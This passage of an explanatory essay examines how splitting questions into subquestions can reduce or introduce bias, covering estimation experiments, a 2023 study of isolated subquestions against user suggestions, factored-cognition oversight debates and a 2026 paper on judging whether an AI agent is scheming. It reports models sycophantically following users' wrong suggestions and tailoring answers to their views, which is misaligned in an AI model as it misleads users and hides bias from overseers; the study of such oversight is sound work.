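| Quantity (for the US unless stated) | True value | Direct estimate | Estimate by parts |
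|---|---|---|---|
| Area in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
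| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six large numbers, three of them significantly. It made three of the four small ones worse, though only the increase in error for Argentine immigrants was significant by itself. In that problem, people disagreed about each part as much as about the total, so the parts were no easier to estimate. The errors in the parts were also related. If two parts are both 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

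People's reluctance to use extreme numbers, which can lower a many-stage forecast, may also explain some of these gains. Few people can picture tens of millions of packs of film, but most can picture the number of packs one owner uses in a year. Splitting the film problem therefore replaces most of the extreme numbers with ordinary ones. Splitting a forecast into many stages has the opposite effect when every stage calls for a probability close to 100%. Whether a split reduces or multiplies a bias depends on whether the parts still trigger it.

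Few estimates were accurate, whether or not people split the question. About 11% of the direct estimates and 9% of the estimates by parts were within 10% of the true value. Both groups were overconfident, but those who estimated by parts were slightly less so.

### A user's wrong suggestion

The clearest test with a language model is in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). The test used one model, built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four tasks. Two tasks have questions that take several steps to answer, one covers elementary science, and one covers common misconceptions.

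The model reasoned in three different ways. One of the questions was whether the band the Shins formed before the band Paramore.

- **Chain of thought.** The model writes out its reasoning step by step and then chooses an answer.
- **Subquestions in the same context.** The model asks when the Shins formed, answers that it was 1996, asks the same about Paramore, answers 2004, and then chooses. It can see the original question throughout.
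- **Subquestions in isolated contexts.** The model reads the original question and lists the subquestions. It answers each one in a new context, inserts these answers into any later subquestions that depend on them, and revises the list if necessary. When it has enough information, it sees the original question again with all the subquestions and answers, and chooses.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested for bias in two ways. First, they added a line in which the user said a wrong answer was probably correct but asked for the model's opinion. Second, they gave the model worked examples whose right answer was always choice A, then asked questions with a different right answer. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost in each test.

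| Method | Accuracy without bias | Loss from wrong suggestion | Loss from "always A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, no reasoning | 79.7% | 16.6 | 7.1 |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 21.3 | 1.2 |
| Subquestions, same context | 85.6% | 29.1 | 2.8 |
| Subquestions, isolated contexts | 81.8% | 9.2 | −2.1 (a gain) |

Splitting the question protected the model only when it answered the subquestions in isolated contexts. When it answered them in the same context, the wrong suggestion did more harm than it did with ordinary reasoning or no reasoning. Isolation may not fully explain the benefit, because the final prompt in that method also told the model to defer to the subanswers, describing them as "carefully selected for their correctness and accuracy".

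The "always A" test showed no clear difference between the three ways of reasoning. None of them lost much accuracy, so isolation had little bias to remove, and the researchers think the 2.1-point gain was probably noise.

Isolation reduced accuracy by 4.2 points compared with chain of thought when there was no bias. One reason was lost context, since the model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without the original question. Whether this price is worth paying depends on how often users make wrong suggestions. If the losses in the table apply to the accuracies beside them, a wrong suggestion brings chain of thought down to 64.7% and isolated subquestions to 72.6%. If a share p of questions come with a wrong suggestion and the rest with none, the two methods are equally accurate when

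86.0 − 21.3p = 81.8 − 9.2p,

which gives p ≈ 0.35. Isolation would be more accurate only if more than about a third of questions came with a wrong suggestion. The threshold would be higher if users also made correct suggestions, because a model that follows suggestions benefits from those.

### Where could the remaining 9.2 points come from?

The remaining loss is unlikely to be due to chance, because with 1,200 questions in each condition, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points. The suggestion must still have reached the final answer somehow.

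Let c be the user's suggestion. The decomposer reads it, so the list of subquestions may depend on it, which we can write as D(c) = (q₁, …, qₙ). The final step shows the model the original question again, presumably with the suggestion, so the final answer is

V = R(a(q₁), …, a(qₙ), c).

Isolation keeps c away from the answerers unless the decomposer puts the suggestion into a subquestion. But c can still affect which subquestions the model asks and how it uses the answers at the end.

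Radhakrishnan and colleagues expect isolation to help as long as the subquestions don't contain the source of the bias, but they note that the model could still ignore subanswers that don't fit its bias when it makes the final choice. They report no experiment that separates these two ways the bias could persist. A later study could do so by showing the suggestion only to the decomposer in one condition and only at the final step in another. If most of the loss remained in the first condition, the subquestions would be carrying the bias.

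In another experiment, the researchers inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning, let it continue from there, and checked whether its final answer changed. It changed on 33.6% of questions with isolated subquestions, 28.7% with subquestions in the same context and 9.6% with chain of thought. The researchers judged that more than two thirds of the inserted mistakes should have changed the answer, so even with isolated subquestions, the model often reached its original answer despite the mistake. It may have corrected itself in later subquestions, or relied on the original question when giving its final answer, a step where a user's suggestion could also influence it.

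Radhakrishnan and colleagues treat greater sensitivity to such mistakes as a sign that the stated reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Faithful reasoning is useful to an overseer who wants to check it, but it doesn't protect against a slanted split, because the more closely the final answer follows the subanswers, the more it depends on which subquestions were chosen.

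One of their printed examples shows how a decomposer can write an assumption into the subquestions. The question asks when you should watch out for vampires, and the right answer is never, because vampires aren't real. The model began each of its first three subquestions with "According to common folklore and mythology". Its fourth subquestion combined the three answers and asked when to watch out for vampires, and the model chose "in dark places". Nobody had suggested a wrong answer, and the answerers worked in isolation, but the subquestions they received contained the mythological framing.

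In a further test, users described their own beliefs before asking a question about philosophy, politics or language technology. A model unaffected by these beliefs would disagree with the user about half the time. This model disagreed 14.7% of the time with isolated subquestions and 4.7% with chain of thought. The researchers do not count this as a success for isolation. The model openly tailored its answers to the user's views, and isolation probably reduced this bias because the subquestions left out the context needed to infer those views. The same loss of context lowers accuracy elsewhere.

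### Later evidence on suggestions

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated this comparison on newer models, but wrong suggestions still mislead them. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), every model tested lost accuracy when the user proposed a wrong answer and gave a reason for it. Models that were better at solving the problems were only slightly more resistant. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best without a suggestion, but they were highly vulnerable when the reason came from another model's mistaken answer.

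Ordinary step-by-step reasoning may reduce bias more in newer models than it did in the 2023 model. According to the full title of *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), reasoning "mitigates (yet masks)" sycophancy. If there is less bias, isolation has less to remove, and the loss of accuracy it causes is harder to justify. But an overseer who reads the reasoning may not notice the remaining bias if the reasoning hides it.

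*SWAY* (2026) found that models could resist a user's suggestions even without isolated contexts. Its prompt led them through a fixed five-step chain of questions and told them not to let the user's premise influence the final answer. This greatly reduced sycophancy in most of the models and datasets, although Claude Haiku sometimes overcorrected and leaned against the user's suggestion. A low sycophancy score doesn't guarantee good answers, since a model that always gave the same answer would also score close to zero.

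Subquestions in a single context did harm in the 2023 experiment and helped in this one. An important difference may be who chose the questions. The 2023 model wrote its own after reading the suggestion, whereas the steps in *SWAY* were the same whatever the user said. But the instruction to ignore the user's premise could also explain the improvement, and the studies used different models and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

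### What isolation can and cannot remove

Isolation removes a bias when the subquestions leave out whatever in the whole question triggers it. It does not remove a bias that the decomposer introduces through the wording of the subquestions, as in Kim and colleagues' slanted questions, or through the choice of what to ask.

Suppose the mayor opens the council meeting by saying that the old bridge should close. Residents who didn't hear her and who each answer one subquestion can't be swayed by the remark. But if the decomposer was at the meeting, the remark may influence the list of subquestions, which the residents will then answer accurately. The first rule of the Mediating Assessments Protocol suggests writing the subquestions before anyone has given an opinion. For a language model, this would mean removing the user's suggestion before the decomposer reads the question and keeping it out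 of the final step.

These precautions can also remove useful information. If the mayor wants to close the bridge because she has read a new inspection report, the decomposer needs to know what the report found. The precautions also would not change the engineer's list, because the engineer would have asked the same questions whether or not the mayor had spoken.

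## Can an overseer detect and repair a slanted decomposition?

An overseer who can delegate questions to assistants can also ask them how to split a question. Before the council meets, the engineer could ask them how else to break down the decision about the bridge, what her list leaves out, and what someone who wanted the bridge open would ask. Good replies might help her correct her own slant. Critics doubt that this would work for the slants that matter most. Simpler checks each catch some slants and miss others.

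### The hope of self-correction

In Stuhlmüller's 2018 presentation of factored cognition, an overseer given a hard problem first asks, "What approach should we take?" One assistant, who may have assistants too, works out an approach, and another carries it out. The overseer can put more effort into the first question when the choice of approach matters, and can also ask how to look for good approaches. Stuhlmüller thought factored cognition would need this step to produce very good solutions, because people can't be relied on to pick a good split directly.

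Christiano describes a related hope in *Universality and security amplification*, where he imagines many copies of himself working on one problem and expects each copy to help the group "notice and correct mistakes".

Self-correction should work best when the decomposer has simply forgotten something. If five people each write a list, and each independently has a 60% chance of forgetting ambulances, the chance that all five forget them is only about 8%. The engineer then only has to recognise that ambulances matter when she reads someone else's list, which is easier than thinking of them herself.

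### Who judges the alternatives?

A slant can also come from what the decomposer considers relevant. If the engineer thinks the decision is only about the bridge's structure, she will cross out the ambulance question no matter how many assistants suggest it, because she judges their suggestions by the same sense of relevance that produced her own list.

The engineer could ask an assistant to choose between the lists, but she would have to explain what makes a list good or let the assistant decide that too. Asking for advice on that decision raises the same problem again. Since time and money are limited, the process ends with a choice that nobody has checked. That last choice may be easier than the original one, so the advice can help, but it offers little protection against a view of what matters that she and her assistants share.

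Using more copies of the same assistant doesn't solve this. Christiano explains why in a discussion of sabotage. If a copy of him turned destructive on one day in a million, a large group would rarely contain more than one such copy. But if a clever argument could turn him against the group, showing it to ten copies would turn all ten. A blind spot shared by every copy is like the clever argument, since adding copies doesn't correct it.

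Christiano also gives an example of a split that goes wrong although both subquestions look harmless. The first is "What does the user want?" and the second is "What behavior is best according to those values?" The first answer can only be an estimate of the user's values. The second question is worded as if that estimate were exact, so the system may act on the estimate even where it is wrong, with no reason to check with the user. Christiano writes that he would have caused this "by accident, after taking innocuous steps". He prefers to ask what to do *given a best guess* about the user's values, which leaves room to learn more about them.

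Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's approach, at first looked for the flaw in the wrong place because he assumed that the estimate would include its own uncertainty. He already knew that something was wrong with the split and had only two short questions to examine. An overseer reviewing a long list of subquestions that nobody has flagged would have a harder job.

### Low-bandwidth and high-bandwidth oversight

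Wei Dai's main objection is about knowledge that people can use but can't put into words. A fluent French speaker can translate a sentence after reading all of it, but can't explain the process well enough for others to do it in pieces. If each person saw only part of the sentence, the translation would get worse.

Christiano accepts this and proposes "to go on breaking tasks down anyway". He expects the result to be an "impoverished overseer", which might eventually know no French and could only recommend using a dictionary. He thinks this may be acceptable if the system learns to make good use of outside sources, including human experts. Wei Dai replies that understanding a request and knowing how to be helpful also depend on such knowledge, so an overseer that works in small pieces would take requests too literally and often miss a sentence's second meaning.

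The sense that something is missing from a list is probably similar. A councillor who reads the engineer's four questions next to the council's question may feel the four are one-sided before being able to say why. Someone who sees the questions one at a time would have nothing to compare them with.

How much the overseer sees therefore matters a great deal. Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, distinguishes two designs.

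- **High-bandwidth oversight.** A person has between 15 minutes and a day to take in as much of the input as they can, and can read the results of any work they delegate.
- **Low-bandwidth oversight.** The overseer can read only inputs from a limited set, and passes anything larger to other copies without looking at it.

Christiano guesses that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would be safe and that a set of 10³⁰ would not. Saunders calculates that this range corresponds to about 10 to 38 words of ordinary English. With so few possible inputs, someone could in principle record the overseer's response to each one and replace the overseer with a lookup table. So anyone who doubts that many linked lookups could detect a slanted list of subquestions has the same reason to doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could.

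The view is this narrow for security reasons. Some inputs, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, might turn an overseer against the task, and one corrupted copy could pass the argument on to others. A high-bandwidth overseer is more exposed to such inputs. This makes the choice between the two designs difficult, because an overseer who can see enough to notice a missing question can also read a persuasive argument for leaving it out.

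Some tasks that seem to require a view of the whole may still be possible when divided into parts. Saunders quotes Christiano's account of a game in which two players argue about whether a picture shows a cat. They support their claims with smaller ones about the ears, then about the lines that form the ears, until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest player could win quite easily. But the picture contains everything the judge needs, and the council has nothing comparable to check when deciding whether a six-minute ambulance delay matters more than rust.

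### Wentworth's case against splitting problems

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that we already know how well people divide up intellectual work, because companies try to do it every day. In his view, they do it badly, even though most employees are trying to help and better methods would be worth a lot of money. He acknowledged that his account of his intuitions was deliberately one-sided.

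One of Wentworth's examples is a contract. The owner of a business knows what the contract should achieve but doesn't know the law, and the lawyer doesn't know the business. Wentworth expects an owner who is also a legal expert to write a much better contract than the two of them could together. The lawyer can't ask about a risk that only the owner would recognise, and the owner doesn't know which details of the business have legal consequences. If either of them wrote a list of subquestions, it would have gaps that the other couldn't see.

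He also describes how a large tree of assistants could favour persuasive answers over correct ones. An assistant ignores its question and argues instead that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. Others find the argument convincing and pass it on. With more assistants, more such messages compete, and the ones people most want to repeat reach the top, even if nobody intends any harm.

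Wentworth had also expected the relay experiment with programming puzzles to fail. A participant told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that someone would eventually ignore them and solve the whole puzzle alone.

Critics replied that companies differ from the proposed systems. Wei Dai pointed out that employees have their own interests, and that standard economic explanations of waste in organisations depend on this. Wentworth answered that he had seen coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who seemed to share a goal. He thinks a lack of information is at least as large a problem as conflicting interests.

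Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave further reasons to doubt the comparison. A system that uses one model in every role needs to learn only once how to work together well, whereas a company has to teach each employee. The system also has far more helpers. After 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each, it approximates an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ members. Wentworth objected that organisations usually seem to get worse as they grow.

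Shah also thinks small experiments with people can't settle the question. He had predicted most of the relay results, and doesn't expect a few people with short turns to solve hard textbook exercises without additional techniques. He says Ought chose very hard tasks because success would have been strong evidence that the approach could be made safe, not because failure would show that it can't work. If he is right, the poor results are only weak evidence against factored cognition. They don't support it either, so people who hope that a group will correct its own splits still need other evidence.

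Shah's first argument is that using one model in every role makes coordination easier. But it also gives the decomposer, the reviewers and whoever reads the final answer the same blind spots, so they are less likely to notice a slanted split. A company with a lawyer, an engineer and a shopkeeper loses time to misunderstandings, but each of them may object to something the others had accepted.

### Contested relevance and shared assumptions

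In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute raised two related problems in a paper about a plan to have AI agents do the research needed to show that the next, more capable agent is safe. The paper is an argument and reports no experiment.

The first problem is that someone has to decide how relevant each piece of evidence is. One subquestion is how much an experiment on a *model organism*, a model that researchers use to study a particular flaw, reveals about whether the next agent is scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). Experts may disagree on the answer even after reading the same results, whereas proposals such as amplification assume that one person can answer each subquestion clearly and correctly. A wrong answer could invalidate every safety assessment that relies on the experiment.

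The second problem is how to combine answers that may all be wrong for the same reason. For example, ten safety papers might all assume that the persona selection model, a framework for understanding AI agents, is correct.

A reader starts with a 20% chance that the new agent is scheming. Each paper reports findings that are three times as likely if the agent is *not* scheming. If the papers were independent, they would divide the odds of scheming by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, leaving a chance of about 1 in 236,000. But the reader, having read all ten, is only 80% confident in the framework, and the papers reveal nothing if it is false. In that case, the chance of scheming is still 20%, so the overall chance is at least

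0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04,

or 1 in 25. An eleventh paper that relies on the same framework can't bring it any lower. The useful next question is whether the framework is correct, and a decomposer who takes the framework for granted won't ask it.

Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of such dependence. The agents may share weights and training data, the human reviewers may share biases, and the research may rely on common methods. Some links are easy to find, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are not. Three papers can be dependent as a group even if no two of them are dependent as a pair.

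They suggest borrowing the Bayesian belief network from safety engineering. This is a diagram with arrows from each claim to the claims that depend on it. An assumption shared by ten claims would appear once, with an arrow to each, so nobody could count it ten times. But the diagram will leave out any assumption that the person drawing it has not noticed. Reviewing only a few key papers would also make the evidence easier to combine, but the reviewers would have to trust whoever selected the papers.

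More conventional improvements include training the judges, asking agents to point out their important decisions, and using the Delphi method, in which experts revise their judgments over several rounds of structured feedback. Bowkis and colleagues think these probably won't be enough, because human judgment is limited however well it is organised. They recommend testing new protocols on tasks that a specialist can check but a non-specialist can't, so that researchers know the right answer. This would also be a good way to test the remedies below.

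### Several independent splits

The most direct check is to have several people split the question separately and compare the results. Suppose the council wants to know how likely an emergency is to close the bridge within the next ten years. An engineer, a bridge inspector and a river warden each pick one condition and ask how likely it is, then how likely a closure would be with and without it. Large groups of residents, assigned at random, each answer one of the three lists. The law of total probability then combines each group's answers into a probability of closure.

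| Author | Condition | Chance of condition | Closure if true | Closure if false | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Rust spreads to a third beam | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Inspector | Overweight lorries keep using the bridge | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| River warden | The river has washed soil from under the foundations | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

All three splits are complete, since each condition is either true or false. If the groups had consistent beliefs and were alike before they saw the lists, their answers should be about the same. The council would first want to repeat each list with new residents to see how much the results vary by chance. If they vary by about 0.05, the difference between 0.20 and 0.25 could be chance, but 0.70 needs an explanation.

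The highest estimate, 0.70, has at least two possible explanations. The warden may have reminded residents of a real danger they had overlooked, in which case 0.70 is the best of the three estimates. Or the question about the foundations may have made an unlikely disaster easy to picture, in which case the lower estimates are better. The three numbers are the same either way, so an overseer can tell from them that the framing matters but not which framing is right.

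A majority vote wouldn't help, because the engineer and the inspector trained in the same field and may have the same habits. Averaging wouldn't help either, because the mean, 0.38, is a compromise between two explanations that can't both be correct.

The council needs to find out why the estimates differ. It could show all three groups the warden's question, the riverbed survey and the other two lists, then ask for new estimates. If everyone moves to about 0.70, the first two lists probably left out something important. If everyone settles near 0.25 after seeing that the survey found little erosion, the warden's question probably caused undue alarm. This relies on the residents being able to judge the survey, and people may not be able to judge the evidence for the questions that amplification is meant for.

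Agreement can mislead too. Let t be the answer that the facts support, let s be the error caused by a slant that every decomposer shares, and let dᵢ be the error specific to split i. The result of that split is

Vᵢ = t + s + dᵢ.

The difference between two results is then Vᵢ − Vⱼ = dᵢ − dⱼ. The shared error s cancels, so it can't make the results disagree. Averaging many splits may cancel the individual errors, but the average still contains s. If nobody had consulted the warden and a second engineer had got 0.22, the council would have had three similar numbers and no warning about the river.

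Decomposers who disagree about the subject should share fewer slants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project in which 22 forecasters and experts with opposing views of the risk worked together to find questions behind their disagreement. A council could do something similar by asking the shopkeeper and the engineer to write a list that both accept. They might still agree to leave out the interests of someone absent, such as a patient on the west bank.

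### A direct answer beside the combined one

An overseer can also ask someone to answer the whole question without splitting it, then compare that answer with the one built from the subquestions. In the contract case, the judges could vote on the contract, on the breach and on liability. The court would then see that its votes on the contract and the breach conflict with its vote on liability, and could discuss the conflict before giving a verdict.

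A direct judgment can add useful information even after people have scored the parts, as it did in the Israeli army's interviews. But to detect a slant, the direct answer should come from someone who hasn't seen the list of subquestions, because a person who had just answered the engineer's questions would be influenced by them. Carlsmith's comparison of his own two lists of premises had the same weakness.

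If the direct answer differs from the one built from subquestions, either could be wrong. A person who judges the whole question may be reacting to a first impression that the split was meant to remove. The direct answer is also least reliable on the hardest tasks, where the overseer most needs a comparison. Comparing the two may still catch large errors. For example, a councillor who can't say whether the chance of closure is 0.20 or 0.25 might know enough to be surprised by 0.70.

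### A branch for what is missing

Asking explicitly what the subquestions leave out gives people a chance to raise missing considerations. A box labelled "other" isn't enough, as the students with the pruned fault trees showed.

It is probably better to give one person the sole task of naming what the list leaves out. That person should see the original question and the whole list, and be free to raise points in their own words, unlike the second expert in Ought's experiment, who could only quote the film review.

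But a reviewer can always find something to add, as the AI models did with Dixit and Hosseini's medical rubrics. Someone must decide which suggestions to accept, and that person's sense of relevance again affects the final list. Accepting every suggestion isn't neutral either, since six new questions about trade would give trade more weight.

The branch also can't help when the reviewer sees the subject the same way as the decomposer. Another engineer might add a question about the bolts, but is less likely to add one about ambulances.

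### Varied order and grouping

Changing the order of the subquestions takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. Four subquestions have 24 possible orders, and an overseer could try a random selection of them. If the conclusion changes, it depended partly on the order. The overseer could then average the conclusions over many orders, and should collect all the answers before treating any as settled.

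An overseer can vary the grouping in the same way, by merging some categories and dividing others. If the answer changes, as the engineer's estimate for late steel did, it depends partly on the list. Swapping the answer labels, as Kang did, is a similar check for language models.

Finding a neutral grouping is harder than finding a neutral order. An overseer can list all 24 orders of four questions, but not every way to divide up the reasons for closing a bridge, so the overseer has to choose which groupings are reasonable. Rearranging the questions also adds nothing new, so the engineer's four questions omit ambulances in every order.

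### Answerers who can object

Isolated answerers have little choice but to accept false premises they can't check. An overseer could let them reply "I can't answer this as written" or "This assumes something I haven't seen evidence for." The recombination step would have to keep such replies instead of turning them into "no" or leaving them out. Otherwise, a decomposer could ask five slanted questions, have three rejected, and still get a conclusion from the other two.

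This helps only if answerers use the option. In Kim and colleagues' tests, language models often followed a slanted question even when given all the facts.

Showing answerers the parent question, the larger question their part is supposed to help answer, would give them more context, as it would have for the resident who was asked only about the rust. But the parent question may also contain the misleading suggestion that isolating the answerers was meant to hide from them, as it did in the experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues.

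An overseer could try to get both benefits by asking twice. The answerer first replies without seeing the parent question, then sees it and may revise the reply, giving a reason. If the resident changes "yes" to "yes, but it passed its load test", the overseer learns which fact the narrow question had excluded. If the only reason given for a change is that the mayor wants the bridge closed, the overseer can keep the first answer. This doubles the work, and the first answer may influence the second. Answerers would also miss omissions elsewhere in the list unless they could see all of it.

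### Keeping suggestions from the decomposer

Even with isolated contexts, the decomposer can still read a conclusion suggested in the question, so an overseer could remove that conclusion before the decomposer splits the question. If the mayor asked, "The old bridge is obviously dangerous; should we close it?", the decomposer would see only "Should we close the old bridge?"

Radhakrishnan and colleagues' results suggest that this might help, but can't show how much, because they don't separate the decomposer's influence from the final step's.

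Whoever removes the suggestion has to decide what counts as one, since the mayor's remark may rest on real evidence. Even "Should we close the old bridge?" presents closure as the proposal to test. Asking how people should cross the river would bring in other options, such as a weight limit or a new footbridge. Rewriting the question also frames it, so the rewrite needs checking too.

### Questions chosen by how much they would change a forecast

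A decomposer could also choose subquestions by a measurable standard. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested one such standard, *value of information*, which is how much someone expects the answer to a question to change their forecast of something else. A question has a high value if its answer could change the forecast a lot and neither answer is almost certain in advance.

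The council's forecast of an emergency closure gives a simple illustration. The engineer puts it at 0.30. She thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the next inspection will find rust in a third beam. Her forecast would rise to 0.60 if it did and fall to 0.10 if it didn't. The expected size of the change is

0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.24.

An earthquake would raise her forecast to 0.95, but she puts the probability of one at only 0.01. Asking about an earthquake would change her forecast by about 0.013 on average, so the question about rust is far more useful to her. McCaslin and colleagues used a more refined measure, the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove.

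They applied it to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three *superforecasters*, people with excellent forecasting records, for about an hour each. The interviewees named earlier events that would change their minds, and the researchers turned these into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their forecast of extinction. For comparison, they did the same for ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

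Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. The best interview question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffective response, would be expected to remove 6.34% of a forecaster's uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. Among questions about events by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For events between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

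This is encouraging evidence that people can write more informative questions when they try to, but weaker evidence for the interviews. The researchers chose the popular questions by how many people had answered them, and nobody had written those questions with this measure in mind. The interview questions had gone through a filtering stage, and their writers had adjusted them to be more informative. A fairer test would have experts write questions with the same goal and the same filtering but no tree.

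The numbers also depend on forecasts that people find hard to make. The superforecasters' first answers were often inconsistent. Someone might give extinction a probability of 0.02, some other event 0.30, and extinction given that event 0.10. The last two imply a 0.03 probability that both happen, which is higher than the 0.02 given to extinction itself. The overseer can detect such errors by arithmetic, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong. Nobody will know for decades whether most of these forecasts were accurate.

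A more basic weakness of the method as a remedy for slant is that it measures a question's value using the beliefs of the person judging it. A shopkeeper who was sure that rust had no bearing on the bridge's safety would expect the inspection to change nothing, so the method would give the question about rust a value of zero. If the shopkeeper was wrong, the method would discard the question that could correct the mistake.

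McCaslin and colleagues found hints of this in practice. They compared superforecasters, who thought the risk from AI was low, with 11 experts who were worried about it. Both groups ranked 13 questions. One asked whether AI would make extinction-level pathogens feasible, which the superforecasters ranked fourth and the experts twelfth. The experts ranked a question about machines matching human intelligence third, while the superforecasters ranked it twelfth. The groups were small, and the researchers don't rule out chance.

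The interviews were slanted too. By default, interviewers asked for a series of increasingly strong signs that the risk was rising, and only occasionally for signs that it was falling. Most of the experts already thought the risk was above 10%. Compared with the questions on the forecasting websites, the experts' questions were more often about AI alignment and concrete harms, and less often about the speed of AI progress. The experts might have produced a different set if they had been asked for signs of safety.

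An overseer could respond by having people with opposing views score every question, and keeping any that either side found informative. The council would then ask about both the rust and the shops. It still wouldn't ask about the ambulances if both sides were wrongly confident that the answer would make no difference.
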